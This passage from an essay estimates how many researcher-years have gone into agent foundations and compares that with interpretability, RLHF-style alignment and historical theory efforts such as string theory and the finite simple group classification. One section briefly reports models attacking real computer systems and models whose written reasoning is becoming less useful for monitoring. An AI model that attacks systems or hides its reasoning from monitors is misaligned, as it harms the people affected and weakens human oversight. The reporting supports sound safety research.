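Part-time work covers the research associates, the other independent researchers, Kosoy's group and Dovetail's two leaders, whose ranges all depend heavily on how many hours people worked. Their combined range is wider than the range for MIRI's four years. Part-time work still ranks lower because it depends on several separate guesses, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, whereas the decision about the new directions moves all 46 researcher-years at once. The order would change under the broad scope, which adds another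 19 researcher-years of uncertainty from forum authors alone.

The early years have little effect on the total because there was only about one researcher to count, even though they cover more than half of MIRI's history and the evidence for them is poor. If Yudkowsky had worked full-time on agent foundations from 2003 to 2013, which he clearly didn't, that would be 11 researcher-years, about 7 more than the high estimate includes for that period.

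## How does the total compare with interpretability and RLHF-style alignment?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, has probably received between 3 and 15 times as much work as agent foundations. There are now enough interpretability researchers to do 115 researcher-years of work, the middle-scope total for agent foundations, in between three months and a year. RLHF-style alignment shapes a model's behaviour by further training on human or AI feedback (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). It has received perhaps 15 times as much work as agent foundations, though a lot of that work may have had little to do with safety.

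These are original estimates. They are rougher than the agent foundations total because they start from a few 2025 headcounts instead of names and dates.

### How many people work on each now

Arb's 2025 review divides interpretability into 14 agendas:

| Agenda | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 |
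| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 |
| Activation engineering | 20–100 |
| Seven smaller agendas | 74–254 |

Researchers reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into parts and working out what each part computes. Sparse coding splits the network's internal activity into features that a person can recognise, with only a few active at once.

The ranges add up to 384–934 FTEs, which is too high because the agendas overlap. Sparse coding is one way to find the parts that reverse engineering needs, so someone who does both would fit in either row. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic appears under two of the 14 agendas and under two more elsewhere in the review. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability have the same range, and their lists of people begin with the same seven names. One of the seven is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,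 who presumably does little research.

If the ranges are right, the real number is at least the largest row and at most the sum of the ranges, which only narrows it to between 100 and 934.

McAleese's spreadsheet avoids this problem by giving each organisation a single label. Its ten interpretability rows add up to 122 FTEs, including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. But this method miscounts organisations that do more than one kind of work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a separate team that develops methods and data for training Claude and tests whether the models stay honest and harmless, so some of the 40 probably don't do interpretability. The total also omits Google DeepMind's interpretability team, because McAleese puts all 30 of that company's safety researchers under a miscellaneous heading.

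There are hardly any counts of the people working on RLHF-style alignment. Arb's reviewers describe this work as nudging models by optimising their output. They write that post-training teams at most of the big AI companies do it, and they estimate more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". The qualification matters because post-training teams also improve models at tasks like coding, which companies would want even if nobody worried about safety. McAleese counts only 90 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, so most of the 500 must be people McAleese wouldn't call safety researchers.

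The gap between interpretability and agent foundations is smaller in publications than in FTEs. Arb's reviewers list 202 papers and posts under the 14 interpretability agendas, and 49 under agent foundations and its five neighbours in the middle scope. That's about four to one, whereas McAleese's FTEs give 15 to one (122 to 8), partly because 8 is probably too low. Counting publications doesn't work for RLHF-style alignment. The reviewers list only 18 outputs for more than 500 people, presumably because companies keep most of the work private.

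All of these figures are from 2025. The closest thing to an update is a June 2026 estimate that a few hundred people do direct alignment work of any kind, but it isn't broken down by topic.

### From current staff to total effort

Suppose a field has grown at a steady rate $g$ for a long time and did $E$ researcher-years of work this year. It did $E/(1+g)$ last year, $E/(1+g)^2$ the year before, and so on. All its work to date comes to

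$$E\left(1+\frac{1}{1+g}+\frac{1}{(1+g)^2}+\dots\right)=E\cdot\frac{1+g}{g}$$

At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, a field's total researcher-years are about 5.8 times its current headcount (1.21/0.21). Interpretability had therefore received about 700 researcher-years by the end of 2025 (122 × 5.8), and RLHF-style alignment about 2,900 (500 × 5.8). McAleese's estimate of roughly 600 FTEs in technical AI safety would imply about 3,500 researcher-years for the whole field. Agent foundations would then account for about 3% of that total, compared with 1.3% of current staff.

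The multiple is easy to misuse because it assumes that a field has grown 21% a year. Agent foundations has grown much more slowly, so more of its work is in the past than the multiple implies. Multiplying McAleese's 8 FTEs by 5.8 therefore gives only 46 researcher-years, well under half of the total from counting people.

Interpretability and RLHF-style alignment, by contrast, must have grown faster than the field as a whole, which grew 21% a year. At that rate, 122 interpretability researchers in 2025 would mean 27 in 2017, when Todd put the number of technical safety researchers of all kinds at about 30. Similarly, 500 people doing RLHF-style alignment in 2025 would mean 109 in 2017, but 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 100 people were working on making AI safe that year.

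Faster growth makes the multiple smaller:

| Yearly growth | All work to date, as a multiple of the current year |
|---|---|
| 21% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

A field that doubles every year has done half of all its work in the latest year, so its multiple is 2. A late start also lowers the multiple, because the formula assumes that the field has always existed. If the field grew 21% a year but began only five years ago, the multiple is 3.5.

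For interpretability, the founding dates in McAleese's spreadsheet are a better basis for an estimate than the formula. All ten groups started in 2021 or later, and the six that started in 2024 have 57 of the 122 FTEs. By the end of 2025, the groups had done 406 researcher-years of work if each had its 2025 staff from the year it began, or 217 if each began with one person and grew linearly. Both are far below 700. Adding 11 months of 2026 with no change in staff gives about 330 to 520 researcher-years, or roughly three to four and a half times the agent foundations total.

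About half of that comes from Anthropic's row, so if only 20 of the 40 people there do interpretability, the totals to the end of 2025 fall by about a quarter. But these totals omit Google DeepMind's team, anyone at a university without a row in the spreadsheet, and everything before 2021. A much higher estimate starts with 400 researchers, roughly the sum of the low ends of Arb's ranges. If the number of researchers grew as it did in the faster-starting version of McAleese's groups, they had done about 1,700 researcher-years by November 2026, or 15 times the agent foundations total. The true total is probably nearer the middle of this range than either end.

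RLHF-style alignment has no founding dates from which to estimate growth, so its growth rate is a guess. Growth of 50% to 100% a year gives 1,000 to 1,500 researcher-years by the end of 2025. Adding 11 months of 2026 at the same staffing brings the total to about 1,500 to 2,000, or 13 to 17 times the agent foundations total.

There's some evidence that growth really was this fast. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from March 2023, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. Less than three years later, Arb's figure for post-training alone was over 500. Some of that increase comes from a looser definition, since the AI companies surely had post-training staff in 2023 whom the post didn't count as alignment researchers.

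A stricter definition of alignment could also greatly shrink the RLHF total, but agent foundations would have the larger total only if less than about 6–8% of post-training work counted as alignment.

### How many months of interpretability?

The table shows how long today's researchers would take to do as much work as agent foundations has ever received, in months:

| Current researchers | Narrow (40) | Middle (115) | Broad (165) |
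|---|---|---|---|
| 122 in interpretability (McAleese) | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| 200 in interpretability (top of Arb's range for reverse engineering) | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 400 in interpretability (about the sum of Arb's low ends) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 500 in RLHF-style alignment (Arb) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Under the middle scope, a reasonable single estimate is that interpretability researchers would match the agent foundations total in about seven months. That total is also uncertain. If there are 200 interpretability researchers, they would take about four months to match a total of 70 researcher-years and nearly a year to match 195.

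All of these figures use staffing from 2025. If interpretability has kept growing, as it probably has, the number of months is already smaller.

### The June 2026 dispute

The ratio also depends on which research counts as alignment, and people who work in AI safety disagree about that. On 12 June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett published their post under the title "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment". They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Nguyen and Barnett could name only a few groups that were:

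- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano;
- probably Resolution;
- parts of Google DeepMind;
- some scattered people at universities or working independently.

They classed most other AI safety work as indirect, including capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, and control (getting useful work out of an AI while preventing it from doing damage). They weren't calling this work a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. They later called the title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to refer to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment".

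One commenter replied that probably a few hundred people work directly on alignment, which the commenter agreed was a small number but thought was too many to call "almost nobody". The count included people who study how to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check, how training generalises to new situations, and what goes on inside networks. The commenter thought that leaving out this more incremental work would stretch the definition, because many of the lessons from aligning today's models will probably still matter for stronger ones. The commenter also thought that ARC was doing some of the most promising research on methods that would work at any level of capability, and that most people undervalued such methods.

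Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from current models will carry over. Another commenter gave the likely reasons for doubting that they will, without fully accepting them. A superintelligent AI may be so different from today's models that success with them is weak evidence about it, and people trying to align them will tend to choose methods that work only because the models are weak. Others argued that Nguyen and Barnett didn't apply this test consistently. One reader couldn't see why they counted ARC, whose work the reader called an ambitious and speculative version of interpretability, but nobody who builds on existing interpretability methods. Another objected that they included some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a judge find the right answer, because debate wouldn't scale indefinitely either.

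A reader also pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" could mean finding techniques that work for an AI of any ability, or aligning only the earliest superintelligent systems and leaving them to work out how to align their successors. The second might be much easier, and incremental research looks much more relevant to it.

The choice of definition can reverse the comparison with interpretability, for example if only ARC's interpretability work counts. McAleese gives ARC 4 FTEs and a founding date of 2021, so if it was never larger, it has done at most about 24 researcher-years of work. Agent foundations, with 115, would then have received nearly five times as much work as interpretability, instead of a third or less. Even the narrow total of 40 for agent foundations would be larger than ARC's 24.

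The strict definition is useful for identifying who is trying to solve the problem that agent foundations researchers care about. But it excludes most of the work by people who would call themselves interpretability researchers, so the looser definition makes more sense for comparing how much effort has gone into interpretability.

One reader's comment under the post may also help explain why the other fields grew so much faster. The reader thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because it's hard to see how it fits in with large language models. Five years earlier, the reader wrote, people assumed that building a general AI would take fundamental insights into intelligence and hoped the same insights would show how to steer it. Instead, companies got there with computing power, data, and trial and error.

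Christiano objected that many people working on theory had long expected language models to scale that far, and quoted an essay he had written ten years earlier. Morgan S (2026), in *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later*, credits that essay with helping to start what is now more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety. In the essay, Christiano argued that general AI might arrive without any new ideas about the nature of intelligence, and that researchers should work on aligning such a system without waiting to learn more. He added in his objection that ARC's theory fits current models easily, since ARC just plans to apply its methods to them. Most agent foundations research has no such plan, which probably makes it harder to recruit for.

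### More staff didn't settle interpretability's largest aim

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to break models into understandable components and describe how they work together. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

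Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems that stand in the way of AI going well (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Interpretability has had several times as much work as agent foundations, and two of its best-known teams have given up full explanation as their main goal.

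It would be too strong to say that they failed. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but many of the reasons for the change are urgent needs elsewhere. Researchers have mostly checked on models by reading their answers and written reasoning, which may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes behaved badly, for instance by attacking real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

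The work has also produced useful tools. Anthropic's team is having some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on this, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

So having more researchers helped interpretability achieve a good deal, but not the complete explanation that its most ambitious researchers wanted. This is discouraging for anyone who expects agent foundations to solve its central problems once it has a few hundred researcher-years. But interpretability fell short of its largest aim even with several times as much work and real networks to test ideas on, so the lack of a solution after 115 researcher-years is weak evidence that the problems in agent foundations can't be solved.

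## How does it compare with academic fields of similar ambition?

Mathematicians probably put two to eight times as much work into classifying the finite simple groups as researchers have put into agent foundations, and string theorists had done at least 25 times as much by 2006. But six people laid most of the groundwork for computability theory, and one person founded information theory, both with far less work than has already gone into agent foundations.

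These fields are closer relatives of agent foundations than interpretability is, because their researchers mostly try to build theories and prove theorems. Historians of mathematics and physics tend to count authors, papers and pages, and not hours, so the researcher-years in this table are original estimates:

| Effort | Years counted | People | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | 1984–2006 | more than 1,000 in all | 3,000–10,000 |
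| Classification of finite simple groups | 1954–1981 | more than 100 in all | 200–900 |
| Agent foundations (middle scope) | 2003–2026 | about 30 at present | 70–195 |
| Homotopy type theory | 2006–2013 | about 24 at its peak | 25–50 |
| Computability theory | 1932–1936 | 6 main contributors | 8–30 |
| Information theory | 1939–1948 | 1 | 2–9 |

The classification has by far the best records. The figures for the other academic fields are only good enough to show the order of magnitude.

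### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry. For instance, the six ways to rotate an equilateral triangle or flip it over so that it lands exactly on itself form a group. Mathematicians can break this group down into the three rotations and a single flip. A simple group is one that they can't break down further, so simple groups play roughly the role that prime numbers play in arithmetic. The aim of the classification was to list every finite simple group and prove that the list is complete.

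Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, traces this ambition back to at least the 1890s, but most of the work came much later. Richard Brauer proposed a strategy at a congress in Amsterdam in 1954. It starts from an involution, an element $t$ that returns everything to its original position when applied twice, as a flip does. The centraliser of $t$ is the set of elements for which the order doesn't matter:

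$$C(t)=\{g\in G : gt=tg\}$$

Brauer and Kenneth Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can have a given centraliser. So researchers could go through the possible centralisers and work out which simple groups each one allows, instead of searching through all possible groups. This method works only for groups that contain an involution. In the early 1960s Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group contains one, apart from the cyclic groups of odd prime order, which mathematicians already understood completely.

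The finished theorem states that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a group of Lie type or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest exception is the Monster. Solomon notes that mathematicians predicted it in 1973 but didn't construct it until 1980.

Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, estimates that the classification of finite simple groups involved more than 100 mathematicians over more than 30 years and produced 300 to 500 articles, filling 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages. The Abel Prize (2021) puts the total at 500 papers and more than 10,000 pages. What to count as part of the classification is therefore also unclear, but less so than for agent foundations, since these counts differ by a factor of about two and the narrow and broad totals for agent foundations differ by a factor of four.

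Multiplying 100 people by 30 years gives 3,000 researcher-years, which is far too many, and the same shortcut gave far too many for MIRI. Most of these people were also university teachers with other research interests. If the average contributor spent 5 to 15 years on the classification, at 40–60% of full time, the total is

$$100\times 5\times 0.4=200\quad\text{to}\quad 100\times 15\times 0.6=900$$

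researcher-years, with a geometric mean of about 420.

Counting papers gives a lower answer of 75 to 250 researcher-years, based on 300 to 500 papers at a quarter to half a researcher-year each, the same rate used in the estimate for academics whose results agent foundations used. This is probably too low, because Feit and Thompson's proof alone ran to 255 pages and most of the failed attempts never became papers. Still, it's a reason to think the true figure is in the lower half of the range from 200 to 900.

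If the classification took 420 researcher-years in total and mathematicians worked at a constant rate from 1954 to 1981, they reached 115 researcher-years in about 1961. If the effort instead grew in a straight line from zero, they reached it in about 1968. They had Brauer's strategy by the earlier date and Feit and Thompson's theorem by the later one, but they still had no overall plan. Daniel Gorenstein sketched one in lectures in Chicago in 1972. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Daniel Gorenstein* (2024), some senior group theorists thought it was science fiction, but it turned out to be remarkably close to the eventual proof. Gorenstein also organised the effort and suggested problems for others to work on.

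So a field can be reasonably healthy after 115 researcher-years even if nobody can describe how it will finish. But the comparison with group theory makes agent foundations look better than it should, because group theorists knew exactly what they were trying to prove. They could also tell when they were making progress, since each case they ruled out stayed ruled out. Agent foundations researchers are often still looking for the right definitions, and nobody has written a list of cases that would complete the theory once solved.

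Even with such a clear goal, it was hard to tell when the work was finished. Gorenstein wrote that the classification was complete in February 1981. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, says more cautiously that it appeared to be nearing its end that year. The proof for one large case, the quasithin groups, turned out to have a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with about 1,300 pages. A smaller team is still writing a simpler proof of the whole theorem and has published ten volumes. The estimate of 200 to 900 researcher-years excludes both later projects.

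Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, describe the classification of finite simple groups as the most famous modern collaborative effort to prove a theorem, and argue that its unusual features set it apart from smaller pieces of mathematics. It's therefore a better guide to what a large theoretical effort can achieve when it goes well than to what such an effort typically achieves.

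### Homotopy type theory and string theory

Homotopy type theory is probably the closest match to agent foundations in size. Its founders wanted a new foundation for mathematics, to be used instead of set theory, in which computers could check proofs more naturally. They started with type theory, a formal language in which every object has a type, and noticed that they could treat a type as a space and a proof that two objects are equal as a path between two points in that space. The central new principle is Vladimir Voevodsky's univalence axiom:

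$$(A=B)\simeq(A\simeq B)$$

It means, roughly, that proving two types equal amounts to proving them equivalent. Mathematicians have always treated equivalent structures as if they were the same, and the axiom formally justifies this.

The main ideas of homotopy type theory date from about 2006 to 2009. In 2012–2013 the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton brought together many of the people involved for a year, and they wrote the field's standard textbook. Andrej Bauer, who co-wrote it, said that two dozen mathematicians had produced 600 pages in less than half a year. If those 24 people each spent between half and all of a nine-month academic year on the subject, they did 9 to 18 researcher-years of work. Adding five to ten people (a guess) at half time for the six years before that gives a total of about 25 to 50.

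That effort produced a working theory, a textbook and a list of open problems. One problem was how to compute with the univalence axiom, since a computer that reached it mid-calculation had no rule for what to do next. Thierry Coquand and colleagues solved this a few years later with a variant called cubical type theory. Most mathematicians still use set theory, so the field has not achieved its larger ambition.

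By this measure, agent foundations has had at least as much work as homotopy type theory had when its textbook came out, and probably two to four times as much. *Embedded Agency* is the nearest thing it has to that book, but it mainly describes what nobody understands yet. One likely reason for the difference is that homotopy type theory joined two already mature subjects. Another is that Voevodsky had won a Fields Medal, and the project could attract people with permanent jobs elsewhere.

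String theory, the opposite case, is an attempt to explain all particles and forces, including gravity, with one theory in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings. It became popular in 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that a version of it avoided a mathematical inconsistency that many physicists had expected to be fatal. Lee Smolin, a physicist who worked mainly on a rival approach, wrote in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that more than a thousand scientists had pursued it. If a thousand people each did the equivalent of three to ten full-time years, the total would be 3,000 to 10,000 researcher-years.

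This work produced deep results in mathematics and physics. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the internal states of certain black holes, and got the same entropy that earlier physicists had calculated by a different method. A year later Juan Maldacena found strong evidence that some theories with gravity are equivalent to theories without it. But no experiment had confirmed string theory as a description of the real world, which was Smolin's main complaint. Researchers had by then put at least 25 times as much work into string theory as has gone into agent foundations.

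### Theories with very few founders

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that would decide whether any given statement of basic logic is valid. An example would be enough to show that such a method exists, but proving that none exists requires a precise definition of "mechanical method", which nobody had yet given.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each found a definition and used it to prove in 1936 that the method Hilbert and Ackermann wanted is impossible. Turing's definition was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The modern version of the argument supposes that some machine could always tell whether another machine will eventually stop. One could then build a machine that consults it about itself and does the opposite, which is a contradiction. (The puzzle about the five- and ten-dollar bills has a similar structure.)

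Turing did this in about a year, after hearing Max Newman lecture on the subject in Cambridge in 1935. Church and his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser had been working on related questions in Princeton for several years. Kurt Gödel and Emil Post also contributed definitions. Counting the three Princeton researchers at half time for four years, Turing for one year, and Gödel and Post for half a year each gives the low estimate of 8 researcher-years. Counting all six full-time for five years gives the high estimate of 30, which is certainly too high.

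Information theory had a single founder. Claude Shannon mentioned the idea in a letter in 1939 and published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. He wanted to know how far one can compress a message, and how fast one can send it over a noisy line without errors. If a source produces symbol $i$ with probability $p_i$, the shortest possible encoding uses on average about

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

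bits per symbol. Shannon also proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that one can send messages with as few errors as one likes at any rate below it. During those years he also worked on cryptography and on aiming anti-aircraft guns, so a quarter to all of his time gives 2 to 9 researcher-years.

The two high estimates add up to only 39 researcher-years, about the same as the narrow total for agent foundations. These estimates count only the founding, so they leave out predecessors such as Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, whose 1920s papers on telegraphy Shannon built on, just as the agent foundations total leaves out Brudno. They also leave out the decades of work that followed. Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to build practical ones, and engineers didn't get close to his limit until the 1990s.

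At least two famous examples show that 115 researcher-years can be enough to found a theory. But both are extremely unrepresentative, so they are weak evidence that that much work should have been plenty for agent foundations.

### The small efforts nobody remembers

Turing and Shannon are in the table because they succeeded. Over the same decades, other people must have spent years, alone or with a couple of colleagues, trying to found theories of meaning, creativity or intelligence, and failed. Few published much, and hardly any have biographers.

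Suppose that a fraction $p$ of small theoretical efforts succeed, and that historians record a successful effort with probability $r_s$ and a failed one with probability $r_f$. Among the efforts in the history books, the share of successes is

$$\frac{p\,r_s}{p\,r_s+(1-p)\,r_f}$$

If one small group in 100 succeeds, and historians record every success but only one failure in 100, about half of the recorded groups are successes. A reader would conclude that small groups have an even chance of success when they really have a 1% chance. These numbers are invented, but the error certainly makes success look more likely than it is.

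The error is much smaller for large efforts, because their failures are more likely to be recorded. A thousand people leave behind papers, departments and critics such as Smolin. If each failure has a 90% chance of being recorded, the same formula gives a success rate of 1.1%, which is almost exactly right. So a table like the one above will tend to make small groups look more productive than large ones even if they aren't.

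Some small failures do leave records, usually because the person was already famous for something else. Albert Einstein spent much of his last 30 years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, with a few assistants, and didn't find one. That is up to 30 researcher-years from one of the best physicists, before counting the assistants. If he had been an unknown lecturer, there would probably be no record of the attempt to cite here.

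Selection bias affects the example of the classification too. Colleagues dismissed Gorenstein's plan as science fiction, and he turned out to be right. Memoirs are more likely to record cases like his than dismissed plans that really were hopeless, so his success is little reason for comfort when somebody dismisses an agent foundations agenda.

A fairer sample would have to use groups chosen before anyone knew their results, such as every small theory group that one funder supported in a given year. The founding cases show that success is possible with 10 or 20 researcher-years, but estimating how likely it is would require such a sample.

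### Did anyone seriously try?

Some people in AI safety have made such comparisons. In January 2025, Landau-Taylor argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who fear AI and want to slow it down had so far only accelerated it. In a LessWrong thread about the essay, one commenter replied that the point of buying time is mostly to make technical progress on alignment, which tends to accumulate. The reply led to an argument about how much progress agent foundations had made and how hard anyone had tried.

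One participant had become pessimistic about solving the technical problems even with 100 years of work. They credited logical induction, *Embedded Agency* and progress in decision theory, but didn't feel the best work of the past ten years was on track to be "a clear ~10% of the work needed". They also thought a roughly hundredfold increase in the number of people working on "alignment" had mostly produced research that avoided the real problem.

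Ten years of agent foundations, at an average of about nine researcher-years a year, comes to 90 researcher-years. If that was less than a tenth of the work, the whole job needs more than 900, at least as much as the highest estimate for the classification. The commenter wasn't confident that it makes sense to extrapolate linearly like this, and the classification gives good reason for doubt, since Gorenstein's plan appeared 18 years into a 27-year project. The commenter guessed a 25% chance of success if people had a century to build a field slowly and shape its culture.

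Another commenter disagreed and thought the past decade's progress would look very good in a normal field with no deadline. Their list of insights included natural latents, Orthogonal's work on formal goals, the paper on learned optimisation, and a better understanding of how a mind too small to consider every possible world can still generalise from old data to new. It also included a fair amount of research on what neural networks learn, most of which is interpretability or learning theory and falls outside all three scopes of agent foundations.

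The same commenter put the costs of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, at about €1.2 billion a year, and thought that all funding for technical AI safety and governance over the past 20 years would add up to less than that.

Both halves of this comparison seem about right. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain's subscription to CERN is about £160 million a year, with another £20–30 million for experiments. Britain covers roughly 15% of CERN's budget, so the whole budget is a little over £1 billion, or about €1.2 billion. Someone else in the thread put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion a year. Twenty years at that rate would total $2 billion, more than CERN spends in a year. But spending was much lower in the past, and if it grew by 21% a year, as McAleese found for technical staff, the 20-year total is only about $0.6 billion.

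At $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher-year, 115 researcher-years on agent foundations alone would cost $29–43 million, or what CERN spends in 8 to 12 days. The comparison is not very useful because CERN has to pay for a 27-kilometre tunnel full of superconducting magnets, while agent foundations researchers mainly need salaries. It shows that governments could easily afford much more agent foundations research, but not how much would be enough.

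A third commenter supplied a more useful benchmark, measured in people. They argued that humanity hadn't managed even a "half-assed semi-serious attempt" at the problem. In their view, substantial progress on deep technical problems usually comes from geniuses who appear a few times in a generation, large groups of researchers, or both, and agent foundations had had neither. They added that most people in a large group wouldn't work on the key problem, but progress would still accumulate as long as a few people could recognise an important advance.

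The commenter suggested that another dozen people of Scott Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities would be similar in scale to fields that have made significant progress in a decade. That's 144 people, or 1,440 researcher-years over ten years, which is about 36 times the narrow total for agent foundations, 12 or 13 times the middle total and about 9 times the broad one. At nine researcher-years a year, the field would need 160 years to accumulate that many.

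The total clearly supports the complaint that the effort has been small. But 1,440 researcher-years would be a very large effort by the standards of pure mathematics, since it is more than the highest estimate for the classification. The figure is so large partly because the commenter was thinking of progress within ten years. The commenter also warned that not every field with so many people makes progress. RLHF-style alignment has probably already had 1,500 to 2,000 researcher-years, so the number of people isn't unrealistic for AI safety as a whole, but finding 144 of Garrabrant's calibre who want to do this work would be much harder.

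A member of the field objected to the remark about geniuses, saying that Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat obviously qualify. The commenter replied that they had meant something much rarer: at most half a dozen people alive, each of whom had single-handedly created or transformed a field. Turing and Shannon would pass that test, and Voevodsky might. The founding cases therefore fit the claim about geniuses, but nearly any list of founders would, because people mostly call someone that kind of genius after the theory has worked.

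The member of the field agreed more with the pessimists than with either side of the argument about effort. They suspected that no team gathered today could solve the problem and that it might take many hundreds of geniuses, though they admitted they had made up that number. Their reason was that understanding minds is harder than anything people have done. Three hundred people working for ten years would be 3,000 researcher-years, which equals the low estimate for string theory.

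The commenter who proposed 144 people conceded that the problem might be practically unsolvable. They compared it with Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to put all of mathematics on a single logical foundation, which Gödel showed in 1931 could never be complete. The commenter wrote that if the whole world had worked on it, people might have reached Gödel's result sooner, but most of the extra effort would probably have been wasted.

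## Does a sum of researcher-years measure effort fairly?

A sum of researcher-years fairly measures how much time people spent on a field, but it is a poor guide to how much progress they should have made. It counts ten people working for three years the same as three people working for ten, and a year of a newcomer's work the same as a year of Scott Garrabrant's. It also leaves out AI systems, which now do some of the research.

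### Do researchers add up?

Nate Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with enough vision to lead pursues a new direction. Adding John Wentworth doesn't speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, and Vanessa Kosoy's work doesn't overlap with any of theirs. Sometimes a leader finds one or two people who see things the same way, as Kosoy seems to have done with Alex Appel. Soares thinks such partners and good support might make a leader twice as fast. He tried a few ways to get several leaders to pursue one direction together, but none of them worked.

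He illustrates the worry with a toy model, which he calls crappy. In it, every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. Success therefore comes 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. Ten leaders who had each worked for 12 years would have done 120 researcher-years, slightly more than the middle estimate of the total for agent foundations, but none of them would have finished.

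One reader found it odd to fix the time a researcher needs for a breakthrough at 30 years and suggested making it random, with an average of 30. If each person's chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, the chance that at least one of $n$ people succeeds within $T$ years is $1-e^{-nT/30}$. This depends only on $nT$, the number of researcher-years, so researcher-years would be exactly the right unit.

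The truth is probably somewhere between these models, since most theories need several ideas that build on each other. Suppose each person needs $k$ breakthroughs in a row, which take 30 years in total on average, and nobody shares results. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left(e^{-x}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{x^j}{j!}\right)^{n},\qquad x=\frac{kT}{30}$$

Every column in this table represents 30 researcher-years:

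| What each approach needs | Ten people, three years | Three people, ten years | One person, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Two in a row | 16% | 37% | 59% |
| Three in a row | 4% | 22% | 58% |
| Exactly 30 years of study | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If success takes three breakthroughs in a row, three people working separately for ten years are about six times as likely to succeed as ten people working separately for three. But if everyone could build on each breakthrough immediately, ten people would do as well in three years as one person in 30. So the disagreement is mostly about how well researchers can use each other's work.

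Another reader thought Soares was wrong to treat perfect stacking as the natural expectation. The reader argued that nobody believes a million people could build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. Coordinating a group is also a separate skill from mathematics, in the reader's view, and good researchers should expect to fail at it many times. If all collective work is this hard to divide, every field's total should be adjusted downward, and comparisons between fields may still be valid.

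Alignment may need a bigger discount than most fields. A third reader blamed forum culture, where people enjoy inventing their own formalisms and get more credit for it, whereas academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published. On the other hand, someone who joins now can read about the approaches others have tried, which should make a year of work today more productive than one in 2014.

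### Work that can't be hurried

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares makes a related distinction between serial research, whose steps must come one after another, and parallel research, which many people can do at once. His toy example is an alignment problem that takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year chunks that 180 people could work on side by side and finish in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, which nobody can finish sooner. If general AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of the parallel work, because the remaining 24 years are too few to finish a 25-year chunk.

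The 2014 research agenda is only about 12 years old. If each of its central problems needed 25 years of sequential work, researchers could not have solved any of them yet, no matter how many were hired.

Soares thinks theoretical work is the most serial kind. Many people can observe the behaviour of existing models at once, but finding the right concepts might take a new generation of researchers, who grow up with a half-finished framework and are young enough to replace it. A commenter agreed that mathematics and theory are unusually serial, and contrasted them with engineering, which countries have sped up in wartime. If that's right, interpretability can make better use of a large staff than agent foundations can, and having 3 to 15 times as many researcher-years doesn't mean it should be 3 to 15 times as far along.

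Agent foundations has at least concentrated much of its work in a few long careers. Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kosoy and Wentworth have probably done about a third of the middle total, and most of them have worked in the field for about nine years or more. In Dovetail's ten-week fellowships, by contrast, newcomers spend the first six weeks learning the field. Fifty such fellowships would add almost ten researcher-years to the total, but none of the fellows would have had more than a month to work on a problem.

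### Weighting people by what they produce

A quality-adjusted total multiplies each person's time by a weight:

$$Q=\sum_i q_i h_i$$

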